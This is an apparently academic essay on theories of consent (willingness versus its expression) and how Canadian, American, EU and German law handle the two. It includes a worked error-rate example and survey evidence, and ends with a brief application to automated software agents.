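Keiser thinks the disjunctive account is too weak, because a person can act on a clear yes and still wrong someone who is unwilling. A full hybrid theorist will agree, and can meet Bolinger's worry about moral risk by borrowing Renzo's idea that people forfeit their claim if they deliberately mislead others about their willingness. The recipient can then rely on a deliberate yes without knowing whether it is sincere.

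Bolinger might answer that this restates her clause about communication. She objects to theories on which people receive consent-based permissions that nobody gave, and a rule that always lets the recipient rely on a false yes looks similar. But forfeiture need not apply to someone who says yes under threat. Exempting that person would bring back some of the uncertainty Bolinger wanted to remove, because the recipient may not know about the threat.

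### Ideal and defective consent

Renzo thinks both sides of the debate pay too little attention to the recipient. Consent lets the consent-giver control what others owe her, but it also gives recipients a fair chance to act without wronging anyone. In Renzo's view, forming the right mental state is enough for consent, but consent is ideal only if three conditions hold:

1. the consent-giver has formed the mental state,
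2. there are signs that she has done so, and
3. the recipient is tracking her mental state by responding to those signs.

The signs need not be messages, since a close friend or partner might notice that someone has made a decision before she tries to communicate it. But a guess about what she would probably decide is not enough, as Renzo illustrates with a case from the philosopher Mollie Gerver. A hurricane is about to destroy the porch of Katya's neighbour, who is abroad and cannot contact her. Katya can save it only by entering his property, and she infers that he would want her to. Renzo thinks she may well be permitted to enter, but not on the basis of ideal consent, since she would have drawn the same inference even if the neighbour had decided on a whim to keep her out. Even if such inferences proved more accurate than signs in the long run, Renzo would still prefer people to respond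 to signs, because respecting autonomy means respecting the decision a person has actually made.

Consent is defective if the consent-giver forms the mental state but the recipient is not responding to it. Renzo's main example is a parent who silently lets an estranged son take money from a car. When the police catch the son, the parent can honestly say that he was not stealing. But people normally use consent to guide what others do, whereas here the parent has adjusted to what the son was going to do anyway. Renzo thinks the son may therefore still have a duty to apologise, make amends or explain himself, and perhaps to return the money, though the parent has no claim to any of this.

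Other normative powers can be defective in the same way. A general sees that the troops are about to charge without orders and quickly orders a charge to save face. The order is binding, since a soldier who then refused would be disobeying, but it has not guided anyone. Similarly, a victim may forgive a wrongdoer who has never apologised, but the wrongdoer still ought to apologise.

A mental-state theorist could say that the son should apologise simply because he was culpable. Renzo replies with a case in which the son needs the money to prevent some moral tragedy. The son is then not culpable, but he still seems to owe the parent at least an explanation.

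A hybrid theorist can account for this more simply. The son did not have the parent's consent, because the parent had not expressed it. In the emergency he was justified in taking the money anyway, like someone who takes another person's car to drive a sick child to hospital. People who justifiably take someone else's property often owe the owner an explanation or compensation. This also explains why the parent in particular could ask for one, which Renzo denies. Without the emergency, the apology needs no special explanation either, since Renzo accepts that the son wrongs his parent by trying to take the money without asking.

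The hybrid theorist has more difficulty with the parent's wish to prevent a theft. Renzo insists that this is not forgiveness, because forgiveness follows a wrong and the parent wants to prevent one. On a hybrid theory, the parent can decline to complain but cannot stop the son from becoming a thief. Renzo thinks losing this power would leave people with less control over their lives. But it is hard to know how much weight to give this loss, since the son's behaviour and intentions are the same whether or not the parent uses the power.

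*Consent, uptake, and wronging* (2025) supports the hybrid theorist's verdict on the son, but for a different reason. The article argues that a recipient gains permission only if he recognises that the other person has consented. On this account, the recipient's duty requires him to treat consent as a constraint when he decides what to do. The son ignores that constraint, so he breaches his duty even though the parent has secretly agreed. The argument also implies, contrary to Manson, that someone who takes a motorbike without reading the owner's note wrongs her. This account is more demanding than Räty's proposal, which requires the recipient's acceptance only for permissions that would change a relationship.

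But people can recognise a decision without receiving an expression of it. Renzo's imaginary device, which lights up when an owner gives up her claim, would let her friend recognise her decision even though she had expressed nothing. Requiring recognition therefore supports requiring expression only where people have no other way to find out what someone has decided.

Renzo's ideal consent is close to a full hybrid with an extra condition on the recipient. He rejects the comparison with views that require communication, because on his account outward signs only give access to the decision, and the decision itself releases the recipient. When consent is not ideal, a hybrid theorist says that an unexpressed decision leaves the duty in place, while Renzo says that it removes the duty but may leave something to apologise for.

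### The two mixed cases compared

The table applies the three rivals and both hybrids to the car owner whose attitude and conduct do not match. In each case the friend takes the car.

| Theory | She is willing but has said nothing | She deliberately says yes while inwardly objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | He does not act against her will, but he wrongs her if he took an unjustified risk of doing so | He wrongs her by acting against her will, though he may not be to blame |
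| Disjunctive account | Consent only if the correct theory of intentional consent is a mental-state theory | Consent, unless his best evidence undermines her words |
| Ideal and defective consent | Consent, but defective unless he is responding to signs of her decision | No consent, but she forfeits her claim by misleading him |
| Minimal hybrid | No consent | Consent |
| Full hybrid | No consent | No consent, though a theorist may add that she forfeits her claim |

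Some of these differences affect only what we call the permission. Suppose the owner deliberately said yes and then has to pay for taxis while the car is away. She has no good claim against her friend on the disjunctive account or the minimal hybrid, because she consented. She has none on Renzo's view either, because she forfeited it, and a full hybrid theorist can agree. But pluralism makes it easier to argue that the friend owes her something, since on that view he wronged her.

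If a car's owner was willing to let a friend take it but said nothing, Bolinger thinks that other people should not shift the burden onto her, even if her silent decision counts as consent, because only observable behaviour can change how third parties distribute burdens. A hybrid theorist can reach the same result by saying that the friend took the car without consent.

The theories disagree more sharply if the owner says yes without thinking. Bolinger holds her responsible for her words and would let her bear the cost. Under either hybrid theory, she has not consented, because she neither intended to give permission nor deliberately misled anyone. Renzo suggests that people may sometimes forfeit a claim by misleading others unintentionally. A hybrid theorist who rejects this suggestion has to let the friend bear the cost of a mistake that the owner caused. One who accepts it agrees with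 Bolinger that who bears the cost depends on the owner's careless words, but still denies that she consented.

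## How legal rules combine willingness and expression

Legislators and courts also have to decide what follows when a person's attitude and conduct do not match. They seldom define consent as requiring both willingness and its expression. Most rely on one element or use the two for different purposes.

### Canada

Section 273.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2018) defines consent to sexual activity as "the voluntary agreement of the complainant". Agreement could be an attitude, an expression or both. In *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that whether there was consent depends only on the complainant's attitude.

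The judges were explaining the *actus reus* of sexual assault, the prohibited act that prosecutors must prove in addition to mens rea. The act is touching another person sexually without their consent. Courts assess the touching and its sexual nature objectively, but their approach to consent is "purely subjective". A complainant's conduct is only evidence of whether she is telling the truth when she testifies that she did not want the contact. If the judge or jury believes her, they must find that she did not consent, however strongly her conduct suggests otherwise.

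The judges accepted that people may ordinarily use "consent" to mean active behaviour. They chose the subjective test because the offence is meant to protect each person's control over who touches their body. They also held that a complainant does not consent if she agrees only because she honestly fears violence, even if her fear is unreasonable and she hides it. This supports Ferzan and Westen's view that a Canadian court would regard the frightened hitchhiker as a victim, even though the driver never threatened her.

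Expression becomes important when the court turns to mens rea. In *R. v. Barton* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that "consent" has a different meaning at this stage. An accused man can defend himself by showing that he honestly but mistakenly believed the complainant had communicated her agreement through words or conduct. The Court renamed this defence from mistaken belief in consent to mistaken belief in *communicated* consent, so that nobody would treat assumed willingness as enough. A man who thinks that silence, passivity or ambiguous conduct amounts to consent has made a mistake about the law, which is no defence.

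The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a couple's earlier encounters may show how they usually communicate consent, and so help explain why the accused understood a gesture as agreement. But he cannot rely on a broad agreement to future sex. The Criminal Code requires consent at the time of the act and rules it out if the complainant is unconscious, so nobody can consent in advance to sexual touching that happens while they are asleep.

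The table shows how these rules apply to a competent adult who is under no pressure.

| The complainant | Did she consent? | Can the accused rely on a mistaken belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Is willing and says yes | Yes | He does not need to |
| Is willing but says nothing | Yes | He does not need to |
| Is willing but says no | No | Only if he misunderstood her and thought she had agreed |
| Is unwilling but says yes | No | Yes, if he honestly believed her and took reasonable steps to check |
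| Is unwilling and says nothing | No | Not if he relied on her silence |

Either willingness or apparent agreement can therefore protect the accused, but for different reasons. If the complainant was willing and did not refuse, the accused has not committed the prohibited act. If she was unwilling but said yes, and he reasonably believed her, he has committed the act but is not culpable. This is close to Ferzan's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability.

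If Canadian legislators adopted a full hybrid definition of consent without changing the rules about mistaken belief, only the second row would change. A willing complainant who said nothing would no longer have consented, so a man who relied on her silence would be guilty of sexual assault. In the other four rows, the present law already gives the result a hybrid theorist wants.

The third row is an exception to the subjective test. Under the code, there is no consent if the complainant "expresses, by words or conduct, a lack of agreement", so a refusal is decisive even if she is inwardly willing. Ferzan and Westen discuss a similar rule in Pennsylvania, where legislators in 1995 made it a felony to have sex with someone who has said no. They compare saying no to an umpire's call in baseball. Calling a pitch a strike makes it a strike, and players do not ask what the umpire really meant.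 Ferzan and Westen regard the Pennsylvania rule as a safeguard because it spares courts from interpreting refusals.

This exception complicates the description of Canadian law as attitudinal. In "Undercover Mark", for example, a Canadian court might find that Mark's feigned terror expressed a lack of agreement. If so, his partner would be guilty of the completed offence, not just an attempt.

Judges sometimes confuse the two stages. The New Brunswick Court of Appeal (2020) allowed an appeal because the trial judge had merged the question of whether the complainant consented with whether the accused mistakenly believed she had communicated consent. The trial judge should first have decided whether prosecutors had proved that she did not consent. Otherwise, a court might convict someone for wrongly believing that a willing person had communicated consent.

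Since 1992, an accused man has also had to take reasonable steps, in the circumstances known to him, to find out whether the complainant was consenting. Grant and Benedet (2026) argue that courts are still reluctant to expect men to stop until they find out. They want the Supreme Court to treat failure to take reasonable steps as an independent basis for conviction. Prosecutors could then presumably secure a conviction without proving that the man knew or suspected that the complainant was unwilling. They would still have to prove that she was unwilling, so even this proposal would not create a general duty to check, and a man who never asked would commit no sexual assault if his partner was willing.

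### American definitions

Washington State's criminal definition of consent, in *RCW 9A.44.010*, requires "actual words or conduct indicating freely given agreement" at the time of the act. Under this definition, a willing person who says and does nothing has not consented, and someone who can neither speak nor move, like the person in Hurd's objection to requiring expression, cannot consent.

It is less obvious whether suitable words are enough, because "indicating" has two possible meanings. A fuel gauge can indicate that a tank is full when it is empty, and in this sense an insincere yes can indicate agreement. Ferzan and Westen read the definition this way. On the other reading, words indicate agreement only if the agreement exists, which would make the definition a full hybrid. Ferzan and Westen's reading seems more natural, since Washington's legislators put "actual" before "words or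 conduct" and not before "agreement". The same question arises for the definitions from Vermont, Wisconsin and the District of Columbia that *Justifying and Excusing Sex* cites, which also use "indicating".

A separate civil definition in *RCW 7.113.010* repeats the requirement of words or conduct but adds that "conduct short of voluntary agreement" is not consent. If voluntary agreement is an attitude, the definition is a full hybrid. But the legislators may only have meant that submitting or failing to object is not enough.

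Minnesota's definition of consent has changed in a way that affects people under threat. *Laws of Minnesota 1988 Chapter 413* (1988) defined consent as "a voluntary uncoerced manifestation of a present agreement". The *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) defines it as "words or overt actions by a person indicating a freely given present agreement". The 1988 definition required the expression itself to be free, whereas the current one requires it to indicate an agreement that is free.

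This matters in "Terrorized Susan", where Susan hides her fear of her boyfriend while inviting a passer-by to have sex. Under the 1988 wording, she did not consent, because her invitation was coerced. Under the current wording, her invitation seems to indicate free agreement. A court that understood "indicating" as Ferzan and Westen do would therefore have to find that she consented, unless another rule about coercion applied.

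The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that drafts model statutes, considered using expression to define a lesser offence. According to Ferzan, a 2015 draft of its Model Penal Code made it a felony to have sex with someone who had refused and a misdemeanour to have sex with someone who had not expressed agreement by words or conduct. In 2016, the Institute's members instead approved a definition of consent as willingness, a mental state that a court may infer from both action and inaction.

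Ferzan thinks a requirement of affirmative expression groups together people who deserve different treatment. A man who knows his partner is unwilling breaks the same rule as a man who carelessly thinks she is willing, since neither has received a yes. As a compromise, she suggests that legislators who require expression should allow a defence for people who honestly, or perhaps reasonably, believe their partner is willing. This would reverse the Canadian arrangement, since the offence would depend on expression and the defence on a belief about willingness. The defence would also protect the man in Dougherty's case of the shy couple, who correctly thinks his partner is willing although she has not said so.

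### Princeton's former definition

University conduct rules can mix two standards of consent. Ferzan and Westen quote a definition that Princeton University then used. Its first sentence described consent as agreement through words and actions "which a reasonable person would interpret as a willingness to participate". The second defined sexual activity as consensual when each partner "willingly and affirmatively chooses to participate". They point out that the first sentence depends on how a reasonable person would interpret someone's behaviour, while the second depends on what that person chose.

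A disciplinary panel would have trouble applying these two sentences to the hitchhiker, who appeared willing but did not willingly choose the sex. The panel could treat both sentences as necessary conditions, which would produce a full hybrid, or treat the second as a loose restatement of the first. The wording does not settle which reading is correct, and whether she consented would depend on the panel's choice.

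A Washington university rule, *WAC 478-121-610*, avoids the problem by using one standard. It requires "words or conduct that reasonably communicate freely given agreement". The standard for capacity is similar. A student cannot obtain consent from someone they knew, or reasonably should have known, was incapacitated. This resembles Westen's prescriptive expressive consent, which requires a person only to appear competent. But under the rule, nobody can obtain consent by force or threats, whether or not the other person looks afraid.

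### Actual and apparent consent in tort law

Tort law concerns when one person can sue another for a wrong such as battery. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which summarises and develops this law, distinguishes actual from apparent consent. Kenneth Simons, who helped to draft it, explains in the abstract of his 2026 article on LexBlog that a person gives actual consent if they are willing for the other person to act. They give apparent consent if the other person reasonably believes that they are willing, even if that belief is mistaken. Either kind of consent is enough to prevent liability.

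Tort law accepts either actual or apparent consent and does not require both. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient without asking has actual consent. If the patient says yes while inwardly objecting, the surgeon has apparent consent. Bolinger's account is also disjunctive, but apparent consent in tort law depends on what it is reasonable to believe, not on what the patient communicated. Bolinger's doctor lacks consent on her account because the nurse was mistaken about the signed form. On Simons's definition, the doctor seems to have apparent consent, in which case the patient could not sue for battery.

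Tort law gives mental-state theorists some support. Ferzan argues that her view of consent as willed acquiescence fits tort law, and Simons's definition of actual consent supports her claim. Apparent consent is harder to classify. A mental-state theorist can regard it as protection for reasonable mistakes, and a disjunctive theorist can regard it as another way of giving permission, but the patient loses the lawsuit either way.

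Simons also recognises hypothetical or presumed consent, which requires neither willingness nor its expression. A person may sometimes act even though they know the other has not actually consented, perhaps because the other is asleep or unconscious, as long as they have no reason to think the other would have refused if asked. This fits Keiser's example of Mona, who wakes her partner Lisa with a kiss. A hybrid theorist can say that Lisa has not consented but that Mona may presume Lisa would. Mona would be protected even if Lisa had secretly come to dislike such kisses.

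Simons is more critical of two other categories. He would abolish constructive consent, which courts occasionally find even when someone objects. He thinks "implied consent", without further explanation, is too vague to be useful. The Supreme Court of Canada has rejected implied consent as a defence to sexual assault, though Canadian courts recognise it in some other contexts.

### Consent to the use of personal data

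The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, governs how organisations use personal data. It defines consent as an "indication of the data subject's wishes" made "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". The indication must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Willingness alone is not enough, because the preamble excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. But it is uncertain whether consent requires real wishes or only a sign of them. Suppose a man deliberately clicks "accept" on a website while inwardly objecting to what the company will do with his data. If the definition requires his click to match his wishes, it is a full hybrid and he has not consented. He has consented if the definition is a minimal hybrid, which requires only that he intend to signal agreement.

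The regulation also requires the company to be able to demonstrate that he consented. The company can record his click but not his attitude, which favours the minimal hybrid. A record cannot prove that he clicked on purpose either, but a clearly labelled button makes an accident unlikely.

In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a user does not consent by leaving a pre-ticked box alone. The judges reasoned that nobody could tell whether such a user had agreed, or had even noticed the box. They evidently wanted the user's action to reveal a decision. But they did not have to consider a user who clicks deliberately while privately objecting, so their reasoning is compatible with both kinds of hybrid.

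### Requiring both parts of a refusal

In 2016, Germany made it an offence to perform sexual acts on someone against their "recognisable will". This wording combines attitude and expression, but for refusal rather than consent. The person must be unwilling, and an observer must be able to recognise this from their words or conduct, such as crying or pushing the other person away.

The main German offence requires an act against a person's recognisable will, so it has the opposite effect to a hybrid definition of consent. If an unwilling person says and does nothing, they have not consented under a hybrid theory, but the offence does not apply because their unwillingness was not recognisable.

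Washington once had a similar rule alongside its expressive definition of consent. In *State of Washington v. Gustavo Duarte Mares* (2015), the state's Court of Appeals quoted a definition of third-degree rape that required that the victim did not consent and that this lack of consent "was clearly expressed by the victim's words or conduct". Someone who froze had not consented, because she had not indicated agreement, but this offence did not cover her unless she had also made her refusal clear.

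German legislators narrowed the gap by also making it a crime to exploit someone's inability to form or express a refusal, to take advantage of surprise, or to exploit a situation in which the victim would face serious harm for resisting. If a person's physical or mental condition significantly limits their ability to form or express their will, the other person must make sure they agree before going ahead. German law therefore expects most adults to make their refusal recognisable, but requires agreement from people who may be unable to do so.

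## Does requiring both reduce error?

A test of consent can mistakenly lead someone to act on an unwilling person or to refuse to act for a willing one. A law that relies on recognisable refusals, as German law mostly does, risks more of the first error, while Washington's requirement of words or conduct risks more of the second.

Applying a full hybrid theory requires two tests, one for whether the person has said yes and another for whether they really accept the act. Because willingness cannot be observed directly, the second test can only be a judgement from other evidence, such as the person's manner or past choices.

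### A worked example

In an invented example, a car-sharing club asks 1,000 owners whether a member may borrow their cars. 700 are willing and 300 are unwilling. Among the willing, 90% say yes and the rest do not reply. Among the unwilling, 5% say yes, perhaps because they find it awkward to refuse. An employee who has not seen the answers judges 90% of the willing owners and 20% of the unwilling ones to be willing.

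If the club relies on the owners' answers, it lends the cars of 15 unwilling owners (5% of 300) and fails to lend those of 70 willing ones (10% of 700). If it relies on the employee, it lends the cars of 60 unwilling owners and fails to lend those of 70 willing ones.

Suppose the club instead requires both a yes and a favourable judgement, and that the errors of the two tests are independent. An unwilling owner who says yes is then no more likely to receive a favourable judgement than one who does not, and the same holds for willing owners. The club lends an unwilling owner's car only if both tests fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 and gives three wrongful go-aheads. A willing owner passes both tests with a probability of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the club lends 567 of the willing owners' cars and blocks 133.

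The club could also lend a car whenever its owner passes either test. It would then block only the 1% of willing owners who fail both, or seven people. But an unwilling owner would keep her car only if she also failed both. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the club would lend the cars of the other 24%, or 72 unwilling owners.

| Rule | Wrongful go-aheads | Needless blocks | Total errors |
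|---|---|---|---|
| A yes alone | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Judgement alone | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Both | 3 | 133 | 136 |
| Either | 72 | 7 | 79 |

Requiring both willingness and its expression produces the fewest wrongly approved loans but the most errors in total. Unwilling owners are safer because the club lends their cars only if both tests are wrong. But an error in either test can block a loan that the owner is willing to make.

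These counts judge every rule by whether it matches the owner's willingness, so they cannot establish what consent is. A behavioural theorist would say that the 15 unwilling owners who deliberately said yes had consented, and a full hybrid theorist would say that the 70 willing owners who did not reply had not consented. If the club relied on judgement alone, it would lend 63 of those 70 owners' cars, so on a full hybrid theory it would act without consent 123 times rather than 60.

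Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* derives the same formulas for identity checks such as fingerprint and voice recognition, and shows that adding a weak test to a strong one can increase the total number of errors. In his example, the strong test makes each kind of error once in 1,000 attempts and the weak one makes each kind once in 100. With 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. If users must pass both tests, the system accepts only one impostor but rejects 1,099 genuine users, for a total of 1,100 errors.

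Daugman's remedy is to adjust the weaker test so that it rejects fewer genuine users. The club could similarly tell its employee to object only to clear signs of reluctance. Suppose the employee then passes 99% of willing owners and 50% of unwilling ones. Requiring both tests would result in seven or eight wrongful go-aheads and about 76 needless blocks. Compared with relying on a yes alone, this halves the wrongful go-aheads and blocks only about six more willing owners.

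### When the tests fail together

The figure of three wrongful go-aheads assumes that the employee's errors are independent of errors in the answers. Suppose instead that the employee sees the answers first and concludes that everyone who said yes is willing and nobody else is. The club then makes 15 wrongful go-aheads and 70 needless blocks, the same as if it relied on the answers alone. The second test adds nothing, although the club's records will show two passed checks for every go-ahead.

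Errors can also partly overlap. Suppose the employee still passes 20% of unwilling owners overall, but passes 80% of the unwilling owners who say yes. The club then lends the cars of 12 of those 15 owners. If the employee judges willing owners as before, the club still needlessly blocks 133 of them but gets only a quarter of the benefit.

Pressure from others is one reason the errors can coincide. In "Terrorized Susan", the boyfriend's threats make both Susan's words and her manner misleading, so a second test that relies on her manner is likely to fail in one of the cases that seemed to favour a full hybrid theory. The second test would be more independent if it used evidence that the person applying the pressure could not control. A doctor can seek such evidence by asking a patient's relatives to leave the room before discussing an operation.

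The recipient's own wishes can also distort the second test. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study challenges the idea that sexual consent is widely misinterpreted*, reports research by Xin Shi and Emily Impett on mixed-gender couples in China. In one study, both partners in 235 couples described their most recent sexual encounter. In another, 103 couples kept a diary for 21 days. People judged their partners' willingness fairly accurately, but those who felt more willing also tended to assume their partners felt more willing. Someone keen to go ahead might therefore press for a yes and then believe it too readily.

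Shi and Impett studied established couples on occasions when they had sex, so their results may not apply to strangers or to people who wanted to refuse. *Sexual Consent in Committed Relationships* (Willis, Murray and Jozkowski, 2021), a study of only 37 couples, found that those who accurately perceived each other's signals also reported stronger feelings of willingness. If this pattern holds more widely, people may be worst at judging willingness when it is weak, which is when a second test would be most useful.

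### Weighing the two errors

The best rule depends on how much worse a wrongful go-ahead is than a needless block. Suppose it is *c* times as bad. The total harm from relying on a yes is then 15*c* + 70, and the total harm from requiring both tests, with independent errors, is 3*c* + 133. The second test prevents 12 wrongful go-aheads but adds 63 needless blocks, so it reduces total harm if 12*c* > 63, that is, if *c* > 5.25.

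Accepting either test gives a loss of 72*c* + 7, so it is the best rule if *c* is below about 1.1. If *c* is between 1.1 and 5.25, the club should rely on a yes alone. It should never rely on judgement alone, because that blocks as many willing owners as relying on a yes and produces four times as many wrongful go-aheads.

Most people would think *c* is far above 5.25 for sex. It may be lower for surgery, since a patient who needs an operation can die if doctors wrongly conclude he has not consented. For swapping seats on a flight, both errors are minor, so there is no need to ask for more than a yes.

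Anyone who thinks people should sometimes act on consent has already accepted some risk of acting on the unwilling, so they can't consistently say that preventing one wrongful go-ahead justifies any number of needless blocks. The club could prevent every wrongful go-ahead by never lending a car, but this would block all 700 willing owners. It would be better than requiring both tests only if *c* were above 189.

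The threshold also depends on how many of the owners asked are willing. If only 300 were willing and 700 were unwilling, the second test would prevent 28 wrongful go-aheads and add 27 needless blocks, so it would be worthwhile even if the two errors were equally bad. If 700 were willing and the errors overlapped as in the earlier example, *c* would have to be above 21. A second test is therefore most useful when many people are likely to be unwilling and its evidence comes from a different source than the yes.

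If criminal law requires both, a court may also punish a man who goes ahead without the required expression when his partner was willing, although the harm that the law aims to prevent did not occur. Ferzan and Westen describe a trade-off between leaving some victims unprotected under a narrower rule and punishing some defendants unnecessarily under a broader one. They also ask whether it is fair to punish people for following a widespread custom that legislators want to change, and compare this to giving traffic lights new colours before drivers have learned what the colours mean.

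### How often willingness and expression diverge

Most evidence about real divergence between willingness and its expression comes from surveys about sex. For *By the semi-mystical appearance of a condom*, Hickman and Muehlenhard (1999) gave a questionnaire to 378 undergraduates. According to *The Complexities of Sexual Consent Among College Students* (Muehlenhard, Humphreys and colleagues, 2016), the students rated how often they used each of 34 responses to show consent, and how strongly each would indicate consent in an imagined encounter. Men and women both said they most often showed consent by not resisting, and least often by direct words or actions. But they rated direct words and actions as the strongest signs of consent and not resisting as the weakest.

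A lack of resistance is a poor test of willingness because frightened people may not resist either, so a rule that counts it as expression will let through some unwilling people along with many willing ones. A rule that requires direct expression avoids this problem but blocks willing people who would not normally speak. In a 1998 survey that Muehlenhard and colleagues discuss, 28% of students who had agreed to their most recent encounter said they had done so without words. A rule that accepted only words would have blocked those encounters unless the students had behaved differently.

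Small differences in wording can change such results considerably. When men in a later study described how they would let a partner know they were willing, only 2% mentioned just letting it happen. Muehlenhard and colleagues suggest that these men may have imagined starting the encounter themselves, while those in the 1999 study imagined responding to someone else. The earlier questionnaire also left out context. One student wrote that a smile meant consent with her boyfriend but not with a man she hardly knew in a bar.

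More recent studies measure willingness and expression separately. In *Assessing the Within-Person Variability of Internal and External Sexual Consent*, Willis, Jozkowski and colleagues (2021) sent 113 adults three short surveys a day for 28 days and analysed 1,189 sexual encounters. Participants rated five feelings, including comfort, readiness and whether the act felt consensual, and four ways of communicating willingness. On scales from 0 to 10, feelings averaged 8.7 and communication 5.4. The correlation between the two scores across encounters was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

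This does not mean that people often said yes while unwilling. Nearly all participants were in committed relationships and most encounters scored high on willingness, so there were few unwilling people to compare with the rest. A low communication score could mean that a couple did not need to say much. The willingness scale also included arousal, which a person can lack while accepting an act.

The size of the correlation is also uncertain. When Willis and colleagues analysed the four kinds of communication separately, each was more closely related to participants' feelings than the combined score was, which is odd if the combined score is an average of the four. *Developing Valid and Feasible Measures of Sexual Consent for Experience Sampling Methodology* (Willis, Jozkowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.54 in a seven-day pilot with 12 people.

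Moyano, Hidalgo-Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Internal and External Consent in Consensual and Non-Consensual Contexts in Women*, come closer to comparing willing with unwilling people. They surveyed 764 women in Spain, including 252 who had experienced nonconsensual sex. These women reported weaker feelings of willingness and less use of every kind of signal than women describing consensual sex. On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, the average rating for feeling safe was 1.51 for nonconsensual sex and 3.84 for consensual sex. The ratings for a rapid heartbeat were much closer, at 3.17 and 3.40, perhaps because fear and excitement can both cause it.

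The results suggest that willingness and expression usually decline together, as they must for a test based on expression to be useful. But Moyano and colleagues defined consent as willingness when they asked women to classify their experiences, so some difference in feelings was almost guaranteed. The women were also recalling events from any time in their lives.

None of these studies estimates how often an unwilling person says yes, or how often a separate judgement would detect the unwillingness. Replacing the invented figures in the car example would require both estimates. The evidence on needless blocks is stronger, since it shows that many willing people do not express their willingness in the way a strict rule would require.

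### Between consent and refusal

A hybrid theorist must also decide what counts as a refusal. If refusal has the same structure as consent, a person refuses only if they are unwilling and express it. Someone who is silently unwilling has then neither consented nor refused. The same is true of someone who is willing but says no, and of someone who says yes insincerely.

The default for silence then determines who is protected. Suppose that, of the 285 unwilling owners who did not say yes, 200 say no and 85 do not reply. The 70 willing owners who did not say yes also do not reply, so the club has 155 silent owners and cannot tell which of them are willing. If it leaves their cars alone, it makes 15 wrongful go-aheads and 70 needless blocks. If it treats silence as permission, it makes no needless blocks but 100 wrongful go-aheads.

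Hybrid theorists have a reason, independent of these numbers, to favour the first default. The club's members already have a duty not to take an owner's car, so she keeps her claim without having to refuse.

Treating silence as permission also relies on people being able to refuse. In research that Muehlenhard and colleagues review, most students said they would refuse sex verbally, but many young women found it awkward to do so directly. They softened their refusals with excuses or said they were not ready yet. In interviews, some men said they treated a soft refusal as a reason to keep trying. A person may also be too frightened or confused to refuse, or may not have time. Ferzan and Westen describe someone who gently blocks a partner's advances several times, becomes afraid when the partner ignores this, and finally stops responding.

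Treating silence as permission is more reasonable when most people are willing, mistakes do little harm and objecting is easy. For example, the chair of a meeting can treat a vote as unanimous unless somebody objects. Muehlenhard and colleagues note that people often touch an acquaintance briefly on the arm without asking, and that many couples come to assume consent to a kiss. They suspect that most couples never discuss this shift to assuming consent. If so, one partner may not realise that the other now treats silence as permission.

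A willing person may say no, which is a reason not to require both elements for refusal. Ferzan and Westen cite a 1988 survey of female undergraduates in Texas, in which 39% reported sometimes saying no when they meant yes, though they describe such research as somewhat outdated. The figure also counts women who had ever done this, so the share of refusals that were insincere could be much lower, and the figure gives a man little reason to doubt a particular refusal.

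If refusal required actual unwillingness, someone who ignored a "no" could argue that it did not count because the other person was willing. It is safer to treat any expressed refusal as decisive, even if consent requires both willingness and its expression. A willing person who says no can correct the resulting mistake by saying yes, but an unwilling person whose refusal is ignored may be unable to prevent the unwanted act.

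### Unannounced changes of mind

Withdrawal is harder because the recipient already has permission. Suppose an owner lends her car to a friend for the weekend. On Saturday she decides she wants it back but tells nobody. Her friend, two hundred miles away, keeps driving.

On the mental-state view, her consent has ended and he now wrongs her, though he is not to blame. A behavioural theorist will say that he still has permission. A minimal hybrid theorist will most naturally agree, since an intentional act gave him permission and she has done nothing to end it. A full hybrid theorist could say either. If consent requires willingness for as long as it lasts, her change of mind ends it, but if she only needed to be willing when she said yes, the permission continues until she withdraws it.

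Bolinger's comparison between consent-givers and lawmakers gives a reason to think that the permission continues. Drawing on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's requirements for law, she holds that permissions should be relatively stable and observable, and that the permission one person receives should match the one the other gives. A permission that could end silently would be neither stable nor observable, and the friend could never be sure he was still entitled to drive.

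This is much less convincing for sex. If someone stops being willing partway through but is too frightened to speak, it seems wrong to say that they still consent because they said yes earlier. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's subjective test, consent depends on the complainant's state of mind towards the touching "at the time it occurred". A silent change of mind would therefore end consent, though the accused might still have the defence of mistaken belief.

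Many people also reject the idea that consent to begin an encounter implies consent throughout. In a survey of 514 Canadian students that Muehlenhard and colleagues describe, only 35% of men and 22% of women agreed with it. The question did not distinguish silent changes of mind from announced ones. Willis and colleagues found that about 55% of the variation in willingness was between encounters of the same person, so willingness in one encounter is weak evidence of willingness in a later one. They did not measure changes during an encounter.

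A full hybrid theorist can hold that consent ends when either element ends, and still treat the two cases differently. Renzo applied the idea of forfeiture to people who deliberately mislead others, but it could extend to people who knowingly let others rely on a yes they no longer mean. The car's owner could easily send a message, so she has little ground to complain if she chooses not to. But someone who stays silent out of fear has not forfeited anything.

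Recipients can reduce the problem by asking again, but this creates needless blocks. If each willing owner had an independent 10% chance of missing each request, only 73% would answer three in a row, and the club would block about 190 of the 700. People who receive frequent requests may also start approving them out of habit.

A lost message can cause either kind of error. If the owner's yes ends up in a spam folder, her friend leaves the car alone, which is a needless block. If her message asking for the car back is lost, he keeps driving, which is a wrongful go-ahead. Requiring the recipient to understand a message before it takes effect therefore guards against wrongful go-aheads when the owner is giving permission, but not when she is withdrawing it. Someone who worries most about wrongful go-aheads has reason to require understanding for consent but only an attempt for withdrawal. Under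 that rule, a friend who kept driving because he never saw the withdrawal would wrong the owner, but he would not be to blame.

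## What the standard would ask of automated agents

An automated agent is software that acts for someone without a human performing each step. Some records available to it are expressions of permission, such as a message telling it to delete old drafts. Others are only evidence about what someone would accept, such as a log showing that nobody has opened a file for two years.

Neither kind of record lets the agent observe willingness directly, so the closest it can come to applying a full hybrid theory is to act only if:

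1. the consent-giver has validly expressed permission for the act, and
2. there is no adequate sign that they are unwilling.

The philosophers and lawyers discussed so far write mainly about people who give each other permission, so applying their theories to automated agents takes some extrapolation.

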